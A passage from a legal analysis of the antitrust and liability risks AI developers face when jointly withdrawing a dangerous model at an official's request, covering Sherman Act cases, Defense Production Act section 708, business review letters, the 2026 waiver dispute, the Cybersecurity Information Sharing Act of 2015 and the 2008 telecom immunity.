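In the earlier example of an 18-day withdrawal, a developer's 5,000 business customers lost service worth about $296 million. If three developers of that size had agreed on the withdrawal, the combined loss would be about $888 million. Antitrust law triples damages, which would bring the total to roughly $2.7 billion, and plaintiffs could collect the full amount from any one of the three. The contractual cap of twelve months' fees might not limit this liability, because the Supreme Court indicated in *Mitsubishi Motors v. Soler Chrysler-Plymouth* (1985) that it would not enforce a contract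 that waived a customer's antitrust remedies in advance.

The $2.7 billion is a worst case. Anthropic's and OpenAI's business customers have agreed to arbitrate individually, and in *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013) the Court enforced such a clause even though proving the antitrust claim would have cost each merchant far more than it could win. Anthropic's individual subscribers can still bring a class action. If a million of them each lost $120 of service, they would claim $360 million after damages were tripled. Federal law generally limits damages to customers who bought directly from a member of the cartel, which would exclude many who reach a model through a reseller. California's antitrust law also lets indirect buyers sue.

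Violating section 1 is also a crime, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. The Justice Department reserves criminal charges for secret cartels, so it is very unlikely to prosecute a withdrawal that officials requested. Private lawsuits are the greater risk, because plaintiffs don't have to accept the government's view of the emergency.

### Why an official's approval is not enough

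The leading case on official approval is *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940). During the Depression, American oil companies faced a glut of gasoline. A 1933 recovery law let industries adopt codes exempt from antitrust law if the President approved them, and the official in charge of the oil code encouraged the companies to stabilise prices. The major companies then organised a scheme in which each bought surplus gasoline from assigned independent refiners to keep it from lowering market prices. They continued the scheme after the Supreme Court struck down the recovery law in May 1935.

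The Justice Department prosecuted the companies, which wanted to show that federal officials had known about and approved the buying. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of twelve companies and five individuals, and held that it made no difference whether officials had "winked at" the programmes or "tacitly approved them". Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity, which the companies had not followed.

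A developer in 2026 is in much the same position. Congress has again provided a procedure, in section 708 of the Defense Production Act, and a telephone call doesn't satisfy it. Evidence of the call helps explain why the developer acted and may persuade a judge to apply the rule of reason, but it doesn't end the case. Private plaintiffs have four years to sue and federal prosecutors generally have five, so a Justice Department whose leaders took office in 2029 could still bring a case over a withdrawal in December 2026.

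Courts sometimes find that a regulatory statute displaces antitrust law even though it contains no exemption. They grant this implied immunity reluctantly. In *Credit Suisse v. Billing* (2007), investors accused investment banks of colluding over the sale of new shares. The Supreme Court barred the suit because securities regulators had legal power over that conduct and were using it, the conduct was central to the regulated market, and an antitrust court might have punished what the regulators allowed. A developer that withdraws a model at the government's request would fail the first part of this test, because Congress has given no agency general power to supervise the withdrawal of AI models. An export-control order has a statutory basis, but a company that only obeys such an order hasn't made an agreement with a rival and so has little need of the immunity.

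Under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), competitors may jointly ask the government for a measure that hurts competition, and they aren't liable under antitrust law for the harm if the government adopts it. Three developers could therefore jointly ask the Commerce Department to order all of them to switch off a capability, but they could not agree to switch it off while they waited for an answer. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., refused new court-appointed cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal because the lawyers had restrained trade themselves to get the government to act.

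A joint letter from developers to the Commerce Department would be safe under antitrust law, but it could weaken each developer's defence against breach-of-contract claims from its customers. A seller that colludes in bringing about a government order can lose its excuse for not performing the contract.

### Four ways to arrange a joint withdrawal

Suppose testers find that models from three companies will help an attacker break into power-station software, and the Commerce Department wants the models offline by morning.

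The safest method is for the official to call each company separately. Each company hears the evidence about its own model, decides alone and tells only the official its decision. A developer that refuses to go first may ask whether the others have agreed, and the official may be tempted to answer that they will withdraw their models if it does. Passing such assurances between companies can turn separate decisions into an agreement. When Apple entered the e-book market in 2010, it kept telling publishers how many of their rivals had signed its contracts, and in 2015 a federal appeals court upheld the finding that Apple had organised a conspiracy. To avoid this, the official can give each company the same deadline and say nothing about the others, or issue an order to all of them if a statute allows it.

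A shared call is quicker but riskier, because three executives hear the same proposal and each agrees to it in front of the other two. The facts resemble *Interstate Circuit*, except that the proposal comes from a public official with no commercial stake. The call is much safer if only the official speaks and the companies answer separately afterwards. The riskiest subject to discuss is when to switch the models back on. A developer that returns a week before its rivals could take their customers, so all three have a commercial reason to agree on a common date, and a plaintiff's lawyer would look for evidence that they discussed one.

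Under a joint standing protocol, companies agree in writing, in advance, what will trigger a withdrawal and how they will carry it out. A plaintiff can then easily prove an agreement, so the case depends on whether the agreement is reasonable. A protocol is easier to defend if an independent laboratory applies a published test and each company remains free to ignore the result. It is much harder to defend if it penalizes companies that keep their models online. A 1984 statute, now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, limits plaintiffs to their actual losses if companies notify the government of a joint research venture. Joint testing of models might qualify, but a joint decision to stop selling them almost certainly would not, because the statute protects research and production ventures.

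Companies that agree without any official involved take the greatest risk, and good intentions won't protect them. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies had presented their arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government alleged that they had used it to delay the equipment. They settled without admitting wrongdoing and promised to stop. Developers who agreed to hold back a dangerous capability would have a more sympathetic explanation, but an outsider would find it hard to distinguish from the one the carmakers gave at the time.

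| Arrangement | Proof of an agreement between rivals | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | None, unless officials pass assurances between companies | Early dismissal |
| Shared call with officials | Inference from what each company said in front of the others | Rule of reason, with an uncertain outcome |
| Joint standing protocol | The document itself | Rule of reason, and defensible if outsiders apply the test |
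| Agreement between companies alone | Messages and meetings | Possibly illegal per se |

The European Union has its own cartel law, with fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. EU courts excuse companies when a law forced their conduct, but not when an official merely encouraged it. An American request or exemption would therefore give three developers little protection if they agreed to withdraw their models from European customers.

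### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets competitors cooperate under government supervision and gives them a defence if they are sued for it. Much of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it, but this section is permanent. The Act's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so an agreement about models that endanger power stations would plausibly fall within that definition.

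The government has to start the process. The President, or a Senate-confirmed official acting for the President, must find that conditions may directly threaten the national defence or preparedness for it. That official, now the agreement's sponsor, must consult the Attorney General and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, at least ten days before approaching the companies. The sponsor also needs the Attorney General's approval to approach them.

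The companies and officials then draft the agreement at meetings, which the sponsor announces in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, at least seven days ahead. Antitrust officials take part, outsiders can submit their views, and the sponsor keeps a full transcript. Officials can close a meeting to the public to protect classified information, for example about an unpatched flaw in a power station.

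Before the agreement takes effect, the sponsor must certify in writing that it is necessary and send a copy to Congress. The Attorney General must also find that neither a less anticompetitive agreement nor having no agreement would achieve the same purpose, and publish that finding. Antitrust officials monitor the companies' conduct afterwards and can have the agreement changed or ended. It expires after five years unless the government renews it.

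In return, a participating company gets an affirmative defence to civil and criminal claims under federal antitrust law, and to similar claims under state law. It must prove that it followed the statute and the terms of the agreement, and it loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The defence also covers the meetings where companies negotiate the agreement. Section 708 adds a defence to contract claims if carrying out the agreement during an emergency was the main cause of the breach, though the company must do what it can to limit its customers' losses. This may matter as much to a developer as the antitrust defence, because it would cover a voluntary withdrawal that the ordinary rules on government orders might not excuse. Section 707 separately protects companies that comply with directions under the Act.

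The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used section 708 during the Covid-19 pandemic, when hospitals were competing for masks and gowns. It wanted manufacturers and distributors to share information about stocks and coordinate deliveries. On March 27, 2020, an executive order delegated the necessary powers to the Secretaries of Homeland Security and of Health and Human Services. FEMA held a public meeting on May 21, and the agreement took effect on August 17, 143 days after the executive order. The agreement was only a framework, and companies could do most of their coordinating only under more detailed plans of action. FEMA did not publish the first plan, on protective equipment, until December.

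FEMA had little precedent to work from and was drafting during a disaster, so a second agreement might go faster. But the ten days of consultation and seven days of notice alone rule out section 708 for a model that officials want offline by the next morning. Section 708 could work only if the companies and the government had finished the agreement before the emergency. The Maritime Administration has had such an arrangement with shipping companies since 1997, under which the companies commit ships in advance and the military calls on them in stages as it needs them.

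### Business review letters

A company that can't wait for section 708 can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The company describes its plan, and the department's antitrust lawyers say whether they currently intend to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

During the pandemic, five medical suppliers received one of these letters more than four months before FEMA's section 708 agreement took effect. On March 24, 2020, the two agencies promised to answer Covid-19 requests within seven days of receiving the information they needed. By April 4, the Justice Department had cleared the suppliers, including McKesson and Cardinal Health, to work with FEMA on importing and distributing protective equipment.

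The letter is a weaker protection because it states only the department's intentions. The department can change its mind, although according to its rules it has never brought a criminal case against a company that had fully disclosed its plans and received a favourable letter. Customers and state attorneys general can sue regardless. A favourable letter would help a developer in court by showing that specialists had reviewed the plan and seen no cartel, but a judge doesn't have to agree with them. Even seven days is too slow for the evening call, so developers would need to request a letter about a standing protocol in advance.

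### The waiver dispute of autumn 2026

These questions became a public argument in September 2026, although it concerned the speed of AI development, not the withdrawal of models already on sale. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The essay conceded that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support, and it asked the government for what it called a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

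Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably in public the same day. Altman welcomed a federal framework but saw no need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The two positions are compatible if they refer to different kinds of cooperation. Competitors can share test results or publish their safety practices at fairly low risk today, but an agreed limit on how fast they improve their models is close to the conduct the Justice Department challenged in the carmakers' case.

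Six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. They allege that the executives' public exchange was an illegal agreement to slow down that would make their subscriptions worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the complaint also relies on a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. The plaintiffs accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down, and that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

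No ruling in the case appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The court will first have to decide whether the four executives' public praise for an idea amounts to an agreement to carry it out. Much of what the executives endorsed was government action, which *Noerr* lets competitors seek together. But public remarks can support a conspiracy claim. In 2015, passengers sued the four largest US airlines, alleging that the airlines had coordinated seat cuts partly by telling investors that they valued "capacity discipline". A federal judge let the case proceed in 2016, and Southwest and American later paid a combined $60 million to settle.

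The AI subscribers also have to show a loss, which is difficult when the alleged slowdown affects models that nobody has yet sold. Customers could show a loss much more easily after a joint withdrawal, because they could count the days without a service they had paid for. The suit arrived quickly, and that is its main lesson for a developer. A shared call about power stations might lead to a complaint within a week, before the models were back online.

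The Trump administration showed little sympathy for a waiver. On September 15, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, though he called this a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later described the companies' campaign as "moat-digging", meaning an effort to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 described the exemption the companies wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. Outside government, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and argued for structuring the safety talks without an exemption.

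Some senators had been more receptive, and earlier in the year they had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). By November, Amodei was asking instead for legislation that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). If a statute set the limits, the companies would not have to agree on them with each other, so they would not need an antitrust waiver to comply.

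The critics have reason to be suspicious when companies propose the restraint themselves, since slower development also benefits whichever company is ahead. They have less reason when an official asks for a particular model to be taken offline because testers have found a specific danger. An administration that opposes a general waiver could still sponsor a section 708 agreement for emergencies or give developers a favourable letter, because it would be protecting conduct it had requested.

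In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust specialists how the law should treat rival AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. Two of the published answers suggested business review letters. One of the two asked for prompt replies, but also warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another respondent cited the *Professional Engineers* case and doubted that the agencies or courts may weigh safety against lost competition at all. If that respondent is right, guidance can't do much to reassure developers about a joint withdrawal justified only by safety.

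The panel wasn't a representative survey, and its question was about companies acting on their own initiative. Other lawyers are also not very worried about the existing law. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. By contrast, Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation. Its examples include joint testing and information sharing, which take nothing away from customers. Developers have more to fear from a joint withdrawal because it removes models that customers use.

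Developers also have little official guidance. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 without replacing them. The agencies began work on a new version in 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to cover AI safety and security. An analysis in Lawfare proposes that the agencies commit to judging good-faith safety research under the rule of reason, or that Congress pass an antitrust exemption like the one it passed in 2015 for sharing information about cyberattacks. Developers could learn from new guidelines which arrangements the government intends to leave alone, but the guidelines would not bind private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers in California.

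## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act contains the antitrust exemption that Congress passed in 2015, and it also bars many lawsuits against companies that share information about cyberattacks. Before 2015 the government knew too little about attacks on private networks, and companies said they feared being sued if they reported them. Lawyers usually call the statute CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that runs the main sharing programme.

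### What the Act permits and which lawsuits it bars

Section 1503 in the U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, permits a company to monitor its own computer systems, and other people's if they consent in writing. On the same terms, it may operate a "defensive measure", such as a rule that blocks traffic from an attacker's address. It may also exchange defensive measures and "cyber threat indicators" with other companies or the federal government. An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a method of exploiting a flaw in a program. The company must act for a cybersecurity purpose. The permissions then apply "notwithstanding any other provision of law", so a wiretapping or privacy statute can't make the conduct illegal.

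The Act permits more activities than it protects from lawsuits. Under section 1505, *Protection from liability* in the U.S. Code (2024), no one may sue a private company for monitoring, or for sharing or receiving an indicator or a defensive measure, if the company followed the Act. A court must "promptly" dismiss any such suit, which makes this protection an immunity. But section 1505 does not mention *operating* a defensive measure, which the Act also permits, so it does not require a court to dismiss a suit over a measure that damages somebody's business. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) lists "implementing protective actions" among the activities shielded from liability, but that protection is hard to find in the text of the Act.

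Congress also left out an exception that would have weakened the immunity. Under one draft of the legislation, held by the Cyber Policy Portal, courts would not have had to dismiss a lawsuit if the company had been grossly negligent or committed wilful misconduct. Without that exception, the judge mostly has to check what the company shared and how, rather than how careful it was.

Section 1507, *Construction and preemption* in the U.S. Code, provides that nothing in the Act supersedes "any current or future contractual agreement", specifically including terms of service. If a cloud company promised a bank that it would never disclose the bank's data, and then included some of the data in a report to the government, the bank could probably still sue for breach. Section 1505 bars every "cause of action", but the clause on contracts governs the whole Act, including section 1505.

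Section 1507 also overrides state laws that restrict or expressly regulate the activities the Act permits, so a state could not forbid companies to share indicators. The override does not seem to reach general contract law, since that law doesn't single out information sharing and the clause on contracts would otherwise be pointless.

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange threat indicators and defensive measures, and help one another prevent, investigate or mitigate a cyber threat. It does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of customer lists or information about "future competitive planning".

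Sharing under the Act is voluntary. Agencies can't use the Act to demand information from a company, or to make sharing a condition of receiving warnings or winning federal contracts. Companies have no duty under the Act to share information or act on a warning, and it doesn't make them liable for not participating. Congress wrote the protections for companies that choose to help, so they apply without a government order.

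### One indicator's route to the government

Suppose an AI developer's security staff notice that someone is using its model to look for weaknesses in power-station software. The intruder has logged in with a password stolen from a customer's employee. The staff write a report containing the intruder's prompts, the weakness those prompts exposed, the internet addresses involved, the stolen username and the employee's home address, which the staff found in a billing record.

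The developer found all this by reading logs on its own systems, so the immunity for monitoring covers the search. Next it has to decide what counts as an indicator. The prompts and the weakness clearly do, but the developer would have no immunity for sharing a forecast of how much revenue the customer brings in, because that would not be an indicator.

The developer must then remove personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, either by hand or with software. The stolen username can stay because it explains how the intruder got in, but the home address can't. If the developer knowingly sends the address, it violates the Act and loses the immunity. An address that nobody noticed is less serious, because the duty covers only what the company "knows at the time of sharing" to be personal. The developer must also protect the report against unauthorised access.

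To keep its immunity, a company that shares electronically with the government must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's channel, which accepts emails, web forms and automated feeds. Section 1504 of the U.S. Code makes two exceptions. A company may discuss with any federal agency an indicator it has already shared, to explain the threat or develop a defence. A regulated company may also report a threat to its own federal regulator.

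The developer could therefore lose its immunity if an engineer emails the report straight to the Commerce Department official handling the case, unless the department counts as the developer's regulator. The developer would keep its other protections, because the channel requirement applies only to the bar on lawsuits. The Act is less clear about spoken reports, because its description of the channel doesn't mention telephone calls. The cautious course is to file the report with Homeland Security and then call the official about it. The official would receive a copy anyway, because Homeland Security must pass indicators to a group of departments that, according to the U.S. Code, includes Commerce, Defense, Energy, Justice and the Treasury.

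The government must withhold the report from anyone who files a freedom-of-information request. Sharing it with the government does not waive trade-secret protection or legal privilege. Agencies may use it only for purposes the act lists, including cybersecurity, preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes.

Agencies also may not use an indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities, although they may use it to inform rules aimed specifically at cyber threats. This restriction could matter if a developer reported a danger in its own model and the Commerce Department used the report to justify an export-control order against the model. The developer could argue that the department had broken the Act. The department would reply that it was preventing a specific threat, or that it had learned of the danger from its own testers. No court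 appears to have decided such a dispute.

### Two lapses and a series of short renewals

Congress set the Act to expire after ten years, and it lapsed on September 30, 2025, as a government shutdown began. It lapsed again for a few days the following winter. *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), a note by the law firm DWT, gives the dates of both lapses.

| Period | Status of the Act |
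|---|---|
| December 18, 2015 to September 30, 2025 | In force |
| October 1 to November 11, 2025 | Lapsed |
| November 12, 2025 to January 30, 2026 | In force under a temporary renewal |
| January 31 to February 2, 2026 | Lapsed |
| From February 3, 2026 | In force under further temporary renewals |

Anything a company shared before an expiry date stays protected afterwards, because section 1510 preserves the Act for conduct while it was in force. Companies that shared information during a gap have less certain protection. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Wiley Rein, 2026) reported that the February 3 renewal applied retroactively from the original expiry. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* (Inside Privacy, 2026) reported that Congress made no substantive change and only replaced the expiry date in section 1510.

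Both accounts can be right. Section 1510 makes the Act effective for a period beginning on December 18, 2015 and ending on the expiry date. With a new end date, that text describes one unbroken period that includes both gaps. A plaintiff could object that courts expect Congress to be explicit when it takes away an existing right to sue. The plaintiff could add that Congress had explicit wording available, because one of the renewal bills sponsored by Senator Gary Peters expressly made the protections retroactive. The developer of a product in daily use would not want to depend on the outcome of that argument.

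The February renewal ran until September 30, 2026, and this time Congress extended the Act before it lapsed. The Senate passed a stopgap spending bill on August 8, and the House followed by 370 votes to 48 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). The President signed it on September 2 (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*). The bill moved the Act's expiry to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

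In November, 35 industry groups asked for a longer extension (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Companies warn cyber threat sharing could suffer without new legal protections*). The groups, which included banks and utilities, wanted Congress to extend the protections through 2035 in the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Congress had not done so by December 8, when House leaders introduced another stopgap that would fund the government through March 19, 2027 and extend the Act again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*). The Act was still in force that day, but it was due to lapse on December 11 unless the new bill or another one became law.

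Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked any long renewal that lacks an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The Trump administration has repeatedly called for a multi-year renewal. Paul's amendment concerns posts on Twitter and Facebook, not reports of software flaws, but his objection shows that disagreement over how voluntary companies' cooperation is can easily delay a liability shield for it. A shield for AI withdrawals would be at least as vulnerable to that disagreement, since the government would be asking companies to take something away from the public.

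### Whether immunity changed what companies share

Industry argues that companies would share much less without the Act. Wiley Rein, a law firm that advises companies on these rules, says the protections let organisations share "without fear of costly, crippling litigation". Its main example is Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. The firm credits the Act with enabling a stronger response, and quotes an official of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) who praised telephone companies for inviting in the bureau's technical teams. The official doesn't mention immunity in that quotation, and a company that hands information directly to the FBI would not normally qualify for the bar on lawsuits, because it hasn't used the Homeland Security channel. The Act's other protections may still have reassured the companies' lawyers, but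 the example is weak evidence that immunity strengthened the response.

The best figures come from Automated Indicator Sharing, the programme through which Homeland Security exchanges indicators with participants. Each participant signs an agreement and connects a server that sends and receives indicators automatically. In September 2024 the department's inspector general reported that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators shared had dropped by 93 per cent. The immunity remained in force on the same terms throughout that period.

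The fall in the volume of shared indicators does not show that immunity is useless. The Congressional Research Service notes that the programme mainly carries indicators supplied by government agencies, which do not need section 1505. The inspector general attributed much of the fall to a single federal agency that had stopped contributing because of security concerns about the transfer, and criticised the cybersecurity agency for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. A later audit found that the volume had recovered by 2024, though a few participants accounted for most of the increase. The law did not change during these large swings, which suggests that the engineering and the cybersecurity agency's own effort mattered more to the programme than the legal terms did.

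Participation also depends on how useful the shared information is. Earlier audits found that many indicators came with too little context for recipients to act on. A bank that gets thousands of internet addresses a day, with no explanation of which ones are dangerous, has little reason to stay connected or share its own indicators, however well the law protects it.

The programme also misses much of what industry cares about. Companies exchange warnings in private groups, through security vendors and by telephone, and none of that appears in the audits. Some companies were already sharing this way without immunity before the Act, though perhaps less than they would have with it. Four security companies founded the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership group for exchanging threat intelligence, in 2014. That year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission announced that properly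 designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

The six-week lapse in 2025 could have provided a better test, but lawyers and analysts mostly offered predictions before and after it. During the lapse, Morrison Foerster's *Can Cyber Threat Intelligence Sharing Continue After CISA 2015's Lapse?* (2025) advised that sharing was still permissible but carried more legal risk. The Congressional Research Service updated its analysis in May 2026, after both gaps, and still wrote that if the Act expired, companies "may be less willing" to share and the market for security services "may collapse." It gave no figures on what happened during those gaps.

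The closest thing to an observation comes from Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance. He told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing while the law lacked a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or from sharing more. He also described a drop in alerts from the government's cybersecurity agency, which he attributed to staff and budget cuts.

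Daniel's remarks are one well-placed person's impression of a whole year, and the Act was in force for most of it. Companies also had good reason to expect Congress to renew it, perhaps retroactively, so their behavior during a short lapse is weak evidence of what they would do if the Act expired permanently. The first lapse also coincided with a shutdown that disrupted the government's side of the exchange, so any fall in sharing would have been hard to interpret. Still, if companies could not share without immunity, there should have been some visible disruption over those six weeks, and Daniel reported very little.

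Immunity probably makes it easier for a cautious company to join a sharing arrangement and for its lawyers to approve one, but established members seem to keep participating without it for a while. Immunity does not keep a badly run programme active. Privacy was the main worry in 2015, but the Congressional Research Service reports that recent inspector general reviews have found no personal information shared in violation of the Act.

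### Testing the Act on a model withdrawal

Suppose an official phones a developer and describes how its model can help attackers break into power-station software. The description probably qualifies as a cyber threat indicator. Section 650, *Definitions*, in the U.S. Code (2024) defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of software that could "enable or facilitate the defeat of a security control". A model's ability to get past a power station's defences fits this definition, although Congress was surely thinking of ordinary bugs when it wrote the law. The definition of an information system expressly includes industrial control systems, so the Act covers power stations.

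The developer would therefore have immunity for receiving the warning and for sending its own test results back through the right channel. It could also warn rival developers whose models might have the same ability. Daniel told Roll Call that he could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI requires, but he wanted Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on a stronger model's outputs without permission. The definitions do not cover dangers unrelated to computer security, so the Act would not protect even a warning from the testers that the model would help someone make a pathogen.

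Switching off the model is much harder to fit into the Act, although a literal reading of the basic definition of a defensive measure covers it. The Act defines a defensive measure as an action "applied to an information system" that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected cyber threat or vulnerability. Shutting down a hosted model is an action the developer applies to the computers that run it, and it mitigates a suspected threat because attackers lose a tool. The definition doesn't require the company to act on the threatened system, so a measure on the developer's servers can count even though the power stations are somewhere else.

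But the definition excludes any measure that "renders unusable" or substantially harms someone else's information system without their consent. The billing company in the earlier example would argue that its software stopped working when the developer withdrew the model, so the developer had made the billing company's system unusable. The developer would answer that it left that system alone and only stopped supplying a service to it. The developer's reading is more natural, since the exclusion seems aimed at companies that hack back at their attackers. A contract in which the customer accepts emergency withdrawals would strengthen the developer's position, because it could count as consent. Developers that rent computers from a cloud company may also need that company's consent.

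Even if the withdrawal is a defensive measure, section 1503 allows a company to apply one to its own system only "to protect the rights or property of the private entity", meaning the company's own rights or property. The developer could shut the model down if intruders were using it to break into the developer's servers, but in the official's scenario it would be protecting other people's power stations. The developer could claim that it was also protecting its reputation or guarding against later lawsuits, but a judge may well find that too remote. The Act separately allows a company to protect someone else's property with that party's written consent, but the company must then apply the measure to that party's system. Here the developer would be applying it to its own model instead of the power station's computers.

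If a court accepted the developer's reading on all these points, the Act would permit the developer to withdraw the model but would not give it immunity for doing so. Section 1505 bars only suits over monitoring and sharing, so it would not cover a customer's suit over losing access to the model. The customer's claim would also be for breach of contract, which section 1507 preserves. The Act could therefore protect the developer for sharing information with the official but leave it open to suit, so far as its own contracts allow, for doing what the official asked.

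The Act doesn't help the developer much if it refuses, either. The Act creates no duty to act on a warning, but it leaves state negligence law in place, so a family could still sue over a death in a later blackout. The family would be suing because the developer left the model running, not because it received an indicator.

The antitrust exemption covers only part of what companies would want to discuss when planning a joint withdrawal. Three developers could compare the flaw, test one another's fixes and share the prompts attackers had used. They might argue that taking all three models offline counts as "assistance" in mitigating a threat, but customers would call it a boycott, which the Act expressly does not permit. A message proposing a common date for resuming sales would be riskier, because it is hard to describe as anything except future competitive planning.

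## Retroactive immunity for telephone companies in 2008

In 2008, after customers had filed dozens of lawsuits against telephone companies, Congress gave the companies immunity for help they had already given the NSA. Congress passed the 2015 Act to protect companies when they shared information in the future.

### The requests after September 2001

In the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept international calls and emails without warrants. Federal law normally required a court order if one of the people communicating was in the United States. Intelligence agencies had to get the order from a secret court set up by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), and police had to get one under an older wiretap law. According to *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008), the President's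 programme let intelligence officials decide for themselves whether they had a reasonable basis to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda. The administration argued that the President's constitutional powers and Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force made this lawful.

The NSA needed help from private companies because they ran the cables and switches. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the companies had received letters at regular intervals. Every letter stated that the President had authorised the surveillance, and all but one that the Attorney General had determined it to be lawful. The remaining letter, which covered less than sixty days, cited the White House counsel's determination instead. It appears to date from March 2004, when the Justice Department's leaders refused to approve the programme as it stood and the President briefly continued it without their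 approval.

No statute appears to have penalised a company for refusing. Senator Christopher Bond, a leading supporter of immunity, described the companies' cooperation as voluntary. In May 2006 USA Today reported that AT&T, Verizon and BellSouth had also been giving the NSA the calling records of tens of millions of customers. Verizon and BellSouth denied handing over records in bulk, and the newspaper later said it could not confirm that they had contracted to do so.

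Qwest, which ran the local telephone network in 14 mostly western states, refused to hand over its customers' telephone records. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its chief executive until June 2002, explained why in a statement the day after the USA Today report. The lawyer said the government had asked for the records in the autumn of 2001. Nacchio asked whether the government had a warrant or other legal process, and learned that it had none and did not want to seek any, even from the secret FISA court. He concluded that handing over the records would violate federal privacy rules for telephone companies.

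According to USA Today's sources, Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to take its proposal to the FISA court or to get a letter of authorisation from the Attorney General's office, and the agency declined to do either. Qwest also worried about fines, which could have been substantial across millions of records. The sources also said the NSA told Qwest that its competitors were taking part and suggested that it might lose classified contracts if it refused.

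Nacchio had reasons to present the refusal favourably. Prosecutors had charged him with insider trading in 2005, and a jury convicted him in 2007. He claimed in that case that the NSA had first approached Qwest in February 2001, before the attacks, and had then punished the company by withholding work, but the jury never heard the claim. But his lawyer and USA Today's anonymous sources agree that Qwest wanted a legal document and did not get one.

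### *Hepting v. AT&T* and the damages at stake

The New York Times revealed the warrantless interception in December 2005, and Bush confirmed that the NSA was monitoring some international communications. On January 31, 2006, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued AT&T on behalf of Tash Hepting and other customers. The plaintiffs relied partly on documents from Mark Klein, a former AT&T technician, which they said showed how the company had given the NSA access to internet traffic at a building in San Francisco.

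Customers of Verizon, BellSouth, Sprint, T-Mobile and other companies brought similar suits. In August 2006 a judicial panel sent the federal cases to Judge Vaughn Walker in San Francisco. About 40 cases eventually came before him, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*. Some were against the government, and in others the government tried to stop officials in five states from investigating the companies.

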